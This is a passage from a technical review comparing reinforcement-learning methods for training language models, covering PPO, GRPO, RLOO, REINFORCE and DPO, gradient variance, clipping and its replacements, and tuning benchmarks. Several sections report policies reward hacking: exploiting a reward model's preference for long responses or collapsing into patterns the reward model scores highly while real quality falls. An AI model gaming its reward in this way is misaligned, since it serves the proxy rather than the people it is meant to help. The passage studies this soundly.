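For reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues themselves went back to a per-prompt baseline. Their second version subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so their remaining objection is to scaling by each group's own standard deviation. When a 7-billion-parameter model used Python tools on mathematics problems, it averaged 24.1% accuracy with this version, 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO. A more extreme test used only 30 competition problems for training. GRPO learned to solve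 95% of them but none of the next year's problems on a single attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the next year's.

Other comparisons with verifiable rewards rank the methods differently. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes Logic-RL, a study using logic puzzles in which PPO clearly beat GRPO and REINFORCE++. Logic-RL set $\lambda$ to 1, which removes the bias that hurt PPO in the HH sweep. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that REINFORCE was the most accurate method for models that answer questions by searching, and that GRPO often collapsed.

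### Comparing baselines at the same sampling cost

Suppose we can afford a fixed number of responses per update. Should they go to many prompts with one response each, or to fewer prompts with several? Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the variance of the gradient estimate for $N$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

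$$\frac{1}{NG}\,H+\frac{G-1}{NG}\,C .$$

Here $H$ is the variance of the estimate from a single response, and $C$ is the covariance between the estimates from two responses to the same prompt. With $NG$ fixed, the second term grows with $G$, because several responses to one prompt partly repeat the same information. Grouping responses is worthwhile only if the better baseline it provides lowers $H$ enough to offset this increase.

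Whether a leave-one-out baseline gives lower variance than a batch mean depends on how much average rewards differ between prompts. Assume that rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and that all responses have gradients of similar size. With the leave-one-out baseline, the variance of the advantages is then 2 with two responses per prompt and 1.33 with four. If the prompts' average rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, a batch mean gives a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, slightly lower than leave-one-out with four responses. If that standard deviation is 2, the batch mean gives 1 + 4 = 5, much higher than leave-one-out with only two. Differences between reward models and prompt sets could therefore explain why RLOO beat a shared baseline in one study and lost to it in another.

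*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favors spreading the budget over more prompts when every response takes the same compute. If reading a new prompt takes a lot of compute compared with generating a response, several responses per prompt become worthwhile, though the best number grows more slowly than the ratio of prompt compute to response compute. The best number also seems to depend on the total budget. In the mathematics experiments in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), GRPO learned the most from each problem with groups of 32, but smaller groups worked better when the compute budget was small.

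### Measuring the noise directly

Win rates and rewards are only indirect evidence about gradient noise. Few studies measure gradient variance directly in preference training, because doing so takes a lot of memory. The closest substitute is Li and colleagues' comparison of gradient sizes, which used a learned reward model. Most direct measurements come from tasks with verifiable rewards.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the variance of its method's gradient estimates on mathematics and maze problems, with and without a baseline. The baseline always lowered the variance. The reduction was largest with few responses per prompt, and the two variances converged with enough responses. Huang and colleagues measured the ratio of gradient strength to noise when training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The minimum-variance baseline improved both this ratio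 and the model's accuracy over standard baselines.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured bias as well as noise. They call the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient estimate and the true gradient its alignment, $c$. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

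$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}} .$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the result above $c$. Suppose a critic gives $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and a group baseline gives $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. With 256 responses, the result is 0.36 for the critic and 0.25 for the group baseline. With 16,384 responses, it is 0.78 for the critic and 0.90 for the group baseline.

Their measurements on two simulated control tasks fit this account. The noise scale was higher in longer episodes and on the more complex task, where GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, giving both methods the same number of responses per update and measuring accuracy instead of gradients. PPO was generally more accurate with small batches. At about 1,000 responses per update, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic.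 It matched the versions that relied less on the critic at between 256 and about 1,000 responses per update.

If bias matters more in large batches, that might also help explain why removing it raised the win rate much more for Llama than for Pythia in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. They used 2,048 responses per update for Llama with PPO and 256 for Pythia, but the models also differed. The batch sizes at which GRPO caught up on mathematics may not carry over to preference training, because Wei and colleagues gave their critic the correct answer and a worked solution to each problem, and requests for summaries or advice come with no such reference.

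## What happens when clipping is removed or replaced?

Removing clipping takes away PPO's limit on how far its advantage estimates can move the policy within a round. Unlike removing the critic, it doesn't change how PPO makes those estimates. Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping in preference training and found that it made little difference. Three later experiments with learned reward models replaced clipping with a different limit, so they tested which limit to use rather than whether one is needed.

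### Training without clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the HH dialogues using PPO with and without clipping, and compared the reward during training. They also turned off the separate clipping of the critic's predictions. Neither change affected the reward meaningfully, though removing PPO's clipping may have raised it slightly. With $\lambda$ at 1, they then removed the probability ratio as well, which reduces PPO to the ordinary per-token policy gradient.

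In these runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average across all models and datasets. It could act only on the second of the two gradient steps per batch, so if the average covers both steps, clipping affected less than 10% of the loss on the second.

The steps were also small. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of one millionth, two steps barely change the policy, so most probability ratios stay close to one. The ratio makes little difference either, because multiplying a token's gradient by 1.02 hardly changes it.

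The low learning rate limited the updates, as in Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments. Ahmadian and colleagues tried a rate ten times higher for PPO but chose the lower one. The Llama result therefore shows that clipping is redundant when the training settings already keep the policy close to the rollout policy. It does not show whether clipping is needed with larger steps, more steps per batch or older samples.

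The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset, and it measures reward rather than response quality. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.10 remained throughout.

The higher win rates of REINFORCE and RLOO provide some indirect support, since both methods took the same two steps per batch without clipping. These results show that preference training can work well without clipping under these conditions, but they can't measure what clipping adds because the two methods also differ from PPO in other ways.

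### Three replacements for clipping

The three later experiments, all from 2026, compare clipping with another update limit. None includes a run without a limit, so they can show that one limit works better than another, but not that training needs a limit.

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty. For each token, training maximizes

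$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2 .$$

The penalty grows with the square of the ratio's distance from one. The objective peaks at $\rho_t=1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive and at $1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative. Clipping stops training on a token once its ratio reaches these points, whereas the penalty pulls the ratio back if it goes further.

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, tested a loss that fades out smoothly:

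$$\big[\max\big(0,\ \alpha-\mathrm{sign}(\hat A_t)\log\rho_t\big)\big]^2 .$$

This loss reaches zero once the logarithm of the ratio has moved by $\alpha$ in the rewarded direction. The loss uses only the sign of the advantage, so a token's advantage of 0.01 has the same effect as an advantage of 5. The experiment therefore changes both how much each response counts and how the limit works.

The table shows how strongly each objective pushes up the log-probability of a token with an advantage of +1, relative to the push when the ratio is one. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are 0.2.

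| Ratio | Clipping | Quadratic penalty | Smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 |

Both replacements weaken the gradient well before the ratio reaches 1.2, so at the same learning rate they should move the policy in the rewarded direction more gently than clipping does.

Qi and colleagues limit the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. Their method drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. In the earlier example of a rare and a common token, a threshold of 0.15 would keep the rare token and drop the common one, the reverse of what PPO's clipping does. Besides their mathematics experiments, they compared this limit with GRPO's clipping using a learned reward model.

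### Effects on reward

Qi and colleagues replaced clipping with a limit that is looser for rare tokens and stricter for common ones. When they trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, reward rose faster and ended higher with the new limit than with clipping. In one Qwen run, reward reached 51.3 after 150 steps and 70.3 after 450, compared with 36.7 and 45.2 for GRPO, which uses clipping. They made both changes to the limit at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

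Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with leave-one-out advantages from two responses per prompt. Their baseline is called RLOO but, unlike Ahmadian and colleagues' version, it includes PPO's clipping. The reward rose quickly and then leveled off with clipping, while it rose more slowly but steadily with the quadratic penalty. The slower rise fits the weaker push shown in the table.

In Rane and colleagues' experiment, the effect of replacing clipping with a smooth loss depended on how they computed the advantages. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HH prompts, using three random seeds for each method. When they used a critic and GAE, the smooth loss raised the average final reward from 0.195 to 0.500. When they used groups of two responses and no critic, the reward was 0.457 with the smooth loss and 0.488 with clipping.

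The first difference is suggestive because it is nearly three times its standard error, but three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error. The second is smaller than its standard error. Under the reward model, a gain of 0.305 means that the higher-scoring response would be preferred only 58% of the time, and that model scored the preferred response higher in only 60% to 61% of its own training pairs. Rane and colleagues measured reward only on responses generated during training, and they didn't tune the methods separately.

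Rane and colleagues also updated the policy much more aggressively than Ahmadian and colleagues did. They made four passes over each batch at a learning rate ten times higher, although they trained only a small set of added weights. Neither limit kept the policy close to the rollout policy. In the runs with a critic, the average absolute logarithm of the ratio ended between 0.3 and 0.5, above the clipping limit of about 0.2. In the runs without a critic, it mostly stayed between 5 and 13. A value of 5 means a token had become about 150 times more or less likely since the policy generated it.

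Rane and colleagues couldn't determine why the policies without a critic moved so far. They list the small groups, the shorter responses and the placement of the KL penalty among the possible causes. The penalty is a plausible cause because in these runs they added it directly to the loss, where it pushes down the probability of every sampled token. Once the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen past the limit, neither clipping nor the smooth loss opposes a further fall. The large movement may therefore have come from the penalty, which the limits don't cover.

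### Effects on length and judged quality

A higher reward can come from better responses or from features that the reward model scores highly regardless of quality, such as length. Çağatan et al. and Qi et al. tested their policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

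| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| With clipping | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| With the quadratic penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 69.4 | 59.4 |
| With clipping | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| With the limit on absolute probability | 79.9 | 80.9 |

The two Llama policies had almost the same ordinary win rate, but after correction for length, the clipped policy gained only 2 points over the starting model, while the policy trained with the quadratic penalty gained 6. During training, the clipped policy's responses grew longer as its reward rose, while the other policy's responses stayed about the same length. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the clipped policy learned to exploit the reward model's preference for long responses.

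The quadratic penalty and clipping performed similarly on other tests of quality. On Arena-Hard, the quadratic penalty scored 20.1 and clipping scored 21.8, a gap that could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 500 prompts. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, they scored 7.87 and 7.90 respectively. The quadratic penalty's advantage therefore depends mainly on how much one objects to the extra length.

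With Qwen, however, clipping led to shorter responses than the new limit did. Responses averaged 3,147 in length before training, 1,756 after training with clipping, and 2,003 after training with the new limit. The new limit beat clipping by 7.7 points in the ordinary win rate but by only 3.9 after correcting for length, so about half of its advantage seems to come from its longer responses. Because clipping had led to longer responses in the other experiment, its effect on length may depend more on the reward model and the starting policy than on clipping itself.

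Qi and colleagues tested the Qwen policies after 150 steps because later versions scored worse on AlpacaEval, even though their reward was higher. They describe this as reward hacking. Training with an update limit that lets the reward rise faster may therefore need to stop earlier.

### Effects on other abilities

Preference training can also damage abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. Çağatan and colleagues tested their Llama policies on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions such as a word limit, and on six standard benchmarks. The table gives the scores in percent.

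| Benchmark | Before training | Clipping | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 52.5 | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 76.2 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 58.4 | 43.5 | 54.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.7 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 40.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 71.9 | 53.6 | 61.7 |
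| Average of the last six | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

With clipping, the average benchmark score fell by 7.2 points, nearly three times as much as with the quadratic penalty. Most of the drop came from three benchmarks. Winogrande offers two options per question, so the clipped policy's score of 53.6% was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Arithmetic scores improved with both methods, and exam knowledge scores barely changed.

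This is the clearest evidence in preference training that the choice of limit has side effects that don't show up in the reward. But the quadratic penalty may preserve abilities only because it trains the policy less. Çağatan and colleagues took every setting except the objective from an existing library and tuned none of them. A clipped run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have preserved abilities just as well. Testing this would require comparing policies at the same distance from the starting model.

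Their settings also allowed more damage than Ahmadian and colleagues' did. They split each batch of 512 into minibatches of 64, so they took at least eight gradient steps per batch instead of two. They gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.0001, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.10. Clipping may therefore be harmless with Ahmadian and colleagues' settings but inadequate with these.

Gentler updates can be a disadvantage when the policy still has basic things to learn. Çağatan and colleagues also trained Qwen models on mathematics without supervised fine-tuning first. When they used each batch twice, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.9% on GSM8K with clipping and 59.6% with the quadratic penalty, though the scores were much closer on a harder test. The policies trained with the penalty more often left answers unfinished or used the wrong language, so they seem to have been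 slower to learn how to respond rather than how to reason.

### Does clipping bias what the policy learns?

Clipping may also influence which behavior the policy learns. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

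Shao and colleagues argue that clipping lets random rewards change a policy, even though every response is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage and the updates should cancel out. If the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one has an upper limit of 1.2, a token whose old probability was above 0.83 can never reach that limit, because its new probability would have to exceed one. Clipping can therefore stop such a token's probability from falling but never from rising, while it limits rare tokens in both directions. On their account, random updates then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For this model that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which was associated with correct answers.

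In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that Shao and colleagues' appendix also includes successful runs without clipping. Clipping therefore can't be necessary for all of the gains.

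Chen and colleagues' second argument is weaker because it considers the size of clipping's effect but not its direction. They calculate that, with their settings, clipping's correction to the objective is on average at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped term. But with random rewards, the unclipped term averages out over many updates, while a correction that always favored likely tokens would accumulate. If the ratio were exactly 17, the accumulated correction would match the noise from the unclipped term after about 290 (17²) independent updates.

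Another possible explanation for the gains, besides clipping, is that the model had already seen the test problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) combines this explanation with Shao and colleagues' account, arguing that clipping does favor likely tokens, but that this produces memorized answers rather than better reasoning.

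Chen and colleagues doubt that memorization is the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test didn't improve in the same way, while a strong Llama model did. They suggest that wrong rewards harm strong models less. Suppose $c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct responses a total advantage of $c(G-c)/G$ before any rescaling, while coin-flip rewards give them an average of zero. In a group of 16, the average loss is therefore 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The smaller loss can explain why training is smoother for strong models, but an average advantage of zero can't explain why they improve. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, since the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

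In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy's responses consistently became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. Without clipping, a Llama-based reasoning model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. These runs had no KL penalty and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so they were much less protected against instability than Ahmadian and colleagues' runs.

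Qi and colleagues tested the bias against rare tokens more directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers, and removed both clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster than with ordinary clipping, so clipping had slowed learning by holding back rare tokens. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept the responses varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the responses then lost their variety and the reward fell.

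All of these tests of bias used mathematics problems, and it is unclear how far they apply to preference training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math was trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, random rewards did little to improve its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on another.

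## Do simpler methods still win when PPO is well tuned?

PPO did badly in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, but other researchers have got much better results from it on the same datasets. When PPO is well tuned, the simpler methods seem to match its quality but not exceed it, while using fewer computing resources.

### Signs of a weak opponent

Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for both PPO and RLOO, and also tried $2\times10^{-5}$ for RLOO. The extra rate gave RLOO no advantage, because they settled on $10^{-6}$ for every method. But they describe no search over PPO's many other settings, except for $\lambda$ and clipping, which they varied in separate experiments.

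PPO's Llama run on the HH dialogues looks like a partial failure. PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the per-token policy gradient, the method most similar to it. Switching from Pythia to Llama raised PPO's win rate by only 2.8 points, while the win rates of REINFORCE, RLOO and the per-token policy gradient rose by between 14.6 and 20.4 points.

The critic was also trained only briefly. Two passes over at most 112,000 prompts, in batches of 2,048, make about 110 rounds, or 220 gradient steps. A still-inaccurate critic harms training most when $\lambda$ is below 1.

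The per-token policy gradient, which is PPO at $\lambda=1$ without clipping, is probably a better guide to what a tuned PPO would have scored. RLOO with two responses beat PPO by 6.6 points on TL;DR, 18.4 on HH with Pythia and 30.2 on HH with Llama, but it beat the per-token policy gradient by only 3.8, 11.2 and 9.9 points. Part of RLOO's lead comes from generating twice as much text per prompt.

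### Getting PPO to work

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) had already documented how easily PPO goes wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 28,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. With a basic version of PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss looked healthy, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses to be better. The policy had collapsed into a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored highly. Its responses grew longer and more predictable, and Zheng and colleagues found that length, predictability and KL divergence were better signs of the collapse than the reward was.

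They then tested possible remedies one at a time. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Normalizing and capping the rewards or advantages stabilized training for a while, but the same warning signs kept building up. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness gave lasting stability, but the bonus was very sensitive to its settings. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with normalized and capped rewards, a critic trained before the policy starts to change, and several smaller measures. It stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5%. On prompts about helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%.

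Ahmadian and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout, so a missing penalty can't explain their weak PPO results. But they may have missed other details.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's summarization work on TL;DR with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and lists 25 details of the process. One is to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes the probability ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Another is to give a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that doesn't end properly, because the reward model learned to score only finished ones.

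With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from Huang and colleagues' best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. On the same dataset, Ahmadian and colleagues reported win rates of 67.6% for PPO with a Pythia model of the same size and 77.9% for their best RLOO run. However, they used GPT-4 as the judge, and their PPO run used at most about 307,000 responses, compared with a million for Huang and colleagues. Still, PPO can evidently reach win rates in the range of RLOO's.

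It did so with both variance reduction and update limits in use. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, took four gradient steps on each batch with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, and clipped at 0.2. They initialized the critic from the reward model, so it started with some information about summary quality. Any bias from the critic didn't prevent a good result on summaries of at most 53 tokens.

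They trained four random seeds at each size without searching over learning rates, so on the larger models PPO did not need delicate tuning once the code was right. The 1-billion-parameter model was less reliable. Two of its runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and produced strings of words without spaces. The judge preferred their output less than 20% of the time, although both runs had achieved a higher reward even after the KL penalty. The reward model of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, so the flawed reward was at least part of the cause, and a simpler algorithm would have had to optimize the same reward.

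Rescaling the rewards within each minibatch made the summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without rescaling. Short length may also have hurt the PPO run with 16.5-token replies.

### Tuning matters less for preferences than for code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of individual improvements to PPO. Starting from a basic PPO with a batch size of 64, they normalized the advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then increased the batch size (their default is 512), then let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH, and a 34-billion-parameter code model on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest.

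| Version | HH reward | APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | CodeContest problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| And larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| And a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

The HH reward comes from a separate reward model that was not used in training. The code model had five attempts at each APPS problem and 1,000 at each CodeContest problem.

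On code, basic PPO made performance worse, and the three changes made it improve performance instead. On HH, basic PPO already achieved 94% of the final improvement, so by this measure the changes matter little when the reward comes from preferences. They also can't explain the weak Llama run, which used batches of 2,048.

The remaining settings differed more. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the policy and went through the prompts five times. On 100 HH prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, their PPO policy's replies won 57 times, lost 22 times and tied 21 times against the replies people had originally preferred. In the same kind of comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run with the first Llama model won only 32% of the time. The starting models and judging procedures differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

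### A shared rival

None of these PPO studies included REINFORCE or RLOO, but two allow an indirect comparison because they tested PPO against direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It needs no separate reward model and, in its usual form, doesn't generate new responses during training.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO on HH by 9.8 points with Pythia and 29.9 with Llama, but trailed it by 1.0 point on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues found instead that PPO beat DPO on HH, by 42% to 30% of prompts with GPT-4 as the judge and by 45% to 29% with human judges.

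In a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. On HH, the overall scores were 57.9 for PPO and 57.8 for DPO.

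DPO beat PPO by a wide margin on HH only in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, which is another sign that their PPO runs were weak. RLOO with four responses beat DPO in those experiments by 4.7 points with Pythia and 2.2 with Llama. If a tuned PPO also matches or slightly beats DPO, PPO and RLOO can't differ much in performance on this dataset. But comparing two methods through a third is unreliable when the models, judges and training budgets all differ.

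In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. PPO's average score ranged from 55.9 with the worst dataset to 62.2 with the best, a spread nine times its average lead over DPO.

### RLOO and PPO from the same starting models

The most direct comparison with a working PPO implementation is Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024). The company added RLOO to its open-source training library and tested it on TL;DR, using the supervised and reward models of Huang and colleagues. The PPO code followed their list of implementation details.

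Hugging Face describes RLOO's win rate as competitive with PPO's. With two responses per prompt, the 6.9-billion-parameter RLOO policy beat the human-written summaries 78.7% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. Huang and colleagues got a similar win rate of nearly 80% with PPO, using GPT-3.5 as the judge.

RLOO used 50% to 70% less GPU memory than PPO, depending on model size. It ran twice as fast with 1 billion parameters and up to three times as fast with 6.9 billion.

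Removing the critic probably accounts for only part of this. Li and colleagues calculated that ReMax saves 46% of the memory by dropping a critic as large as the policy. RLOO updates one model and PPO updates two, so RLOO can be at most twice as fast if both generate the same number of responses. A threefold speedup must therefore have another source as well. One possible source is that Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory to train PPO at the largest size, which slows training. The savings therefore depend on the hardware, and a team with memory to spare should expect smaller ones.

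Hugging Face's implementation of RLOO also had a numerical problem. It used PPO's clipped objective but applied clipping to the probability ratio of the whole response. The computation used bf16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits, and the probabilities recorded during generation differed slightly from those computed during training. Clipping removed about 3% of the data in PPO but between 20% and 40% in RLOO. Taking more gradient steps per batch hardly changed RLOO's share, so rounding errors, rather than changes in the policy, must have caused most of the clipping.

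A rough calculation shows why rounding errors affect whole responses more than single tokens. In Hugging Face's example, rounding changed the ratio for one token by around 5%, well within the clipping range. If such errors are independent, the logarithm of the ratio for a 50-token response has a standard deviation of about 0.36, which puts more than half of all responses outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping ignores the half of these whose ratio has already passed the limit in the direction the update would push it, so about 29% of all responses drop out of training. RLOO reached 78.7% despite losing this much data. The episode also shows that implementation errors can affect simpler algorithms.

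### A benchmark of seventeen algorithms

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) aimed to give seventeen algorithms an equal chance. They ran more than 3,500 training runs, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. All runs started from 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. The tasks were TL;DR and HH with a learned reward model, and TL;DR again with a rule that rewarded overlap with the reference summary and penalized length.

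For each algorithm, they tried three values of each of three settings, which makes 27 combinations per task. They tuned the learning rate ($10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$) and the weight of the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3) for every algorithm. The third setting was the number of responses per prompt for GRPO, and for PPO and REINFORCE it was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are.

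They picked the best runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare their responses with the supervised model's on 200 prompts. The table shows the win rates in percent and the selected runs' learning rates for the methods most relevant to this debate.

| Method | TL;DR | HH | Learning rate, TL;DR | Learning rate, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
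| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| DPO | 69 | 69 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64 | 67 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| PPO | 58 | 59 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

PPO came tenth of 18 entries on TL;DR (counting the two versions of REINFORCE separately) and tied for sixth on HH. With the 2-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, PPO again came tenth and sixth. It was better than the supervised model but well behind the leaders. The benchmark did not include RLOO. DPO did better here than in the PPO studies, perhaps because Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collects new preferences during training.

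With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 5 points if the errors are independent. PPO's 17-point deficit to GRPO on TL;DR is therefore hard to explain by chance. Its deficits of 11 and 10 points to REINFORCE with a baseline are also likely to be real, but its deficits of 6 and 8 points to REINFORCE without a baseline are less certain.

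The judge is another source of doubt, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a policy that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of the comparisons. Scores of 69% and 75% would then imply nearly perfect policies, which isn't plausible for models of this size. The mistakes are more likely systematic, with the judge favoring certain styles that some algorithms learn more easily than others.

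PPO and actor-critic, the two methods that learn from a critic's predictions, both scored lower than REINFORCE without a baseline in Spangher and colleagues' experiments. These results suggest that the critic is a more likely cause than PPO's trust region, which Spangher and colleagues blame for restraining the policy too much on top of the KL penalty. Actor-critic has no trust region, yet it did no better than PPO. GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipping, and it had the highest score on TL;DR. With a policy and reward model of only 2 billion parameters, the critic may also have been small and inaccurate.

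### How sensitive is each method to its settings?

The selected settings give some indirect evidence of how sensitive each method is to tuning. Both versions of REINFORCE did best with the lowest learning rate and a temperature of 1 on all three tasks, so someone moving to a new task could have reused these settings almost unchanged. PPO's best learning rate was ten times higher on one version of TL;DR than on the other two tasks. Its best temperature was 2 on both versions of TL;DR and 1 on HH.

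A temperature of 2 is a strange choice for training. It takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results, so a token that was 100 times less likely than another becomes only 10 times less likely. A run that does best at this temperature may not be working as intended.

But Spangher and colleagues report the best settings without the range of results for each method, so a reader can't tell whether PPO fails at most settings or does about equally well at many. The lowest learning rate among the best settings was also at the edge of the range they searched, and an even lower one might have changed the ranking.

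An equal number of trials also does not mean equally good tuning. The search covered GRPO's most distinctive setting, group size, but left out batch size and PPO's $\lambda$, clipping range and critic learning rate. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might produce better results from it than their broad survey did.

The critic adds many of these extra choices. *OpenRLHF* (2024), another open-source training library, lists 11 techniques it uses to keep PPO stable. Five concern the critic or the advantages computed from it: starting the critic from the reward model, giving it a higher learning rate than the policy, freezing the policy while the critic learns, GAE, and normalizing the advantages.

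Searching these settings properly takes a lot of compute. The benchmark averaged between 8 and 9 TPU-hours per run, so 27 combinations would take about 230 TPU-hours. Adding three values each for $\lambda$, the clipping range and the critic's learning rate would bring the total to 729 combinations and more than 6,000 TPU-hours. In practice, developers would reuse published values rather than try every combination, and Huang and colleagues' success with a single learning rate shows that this can work.

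### Higher quality or lower cost?

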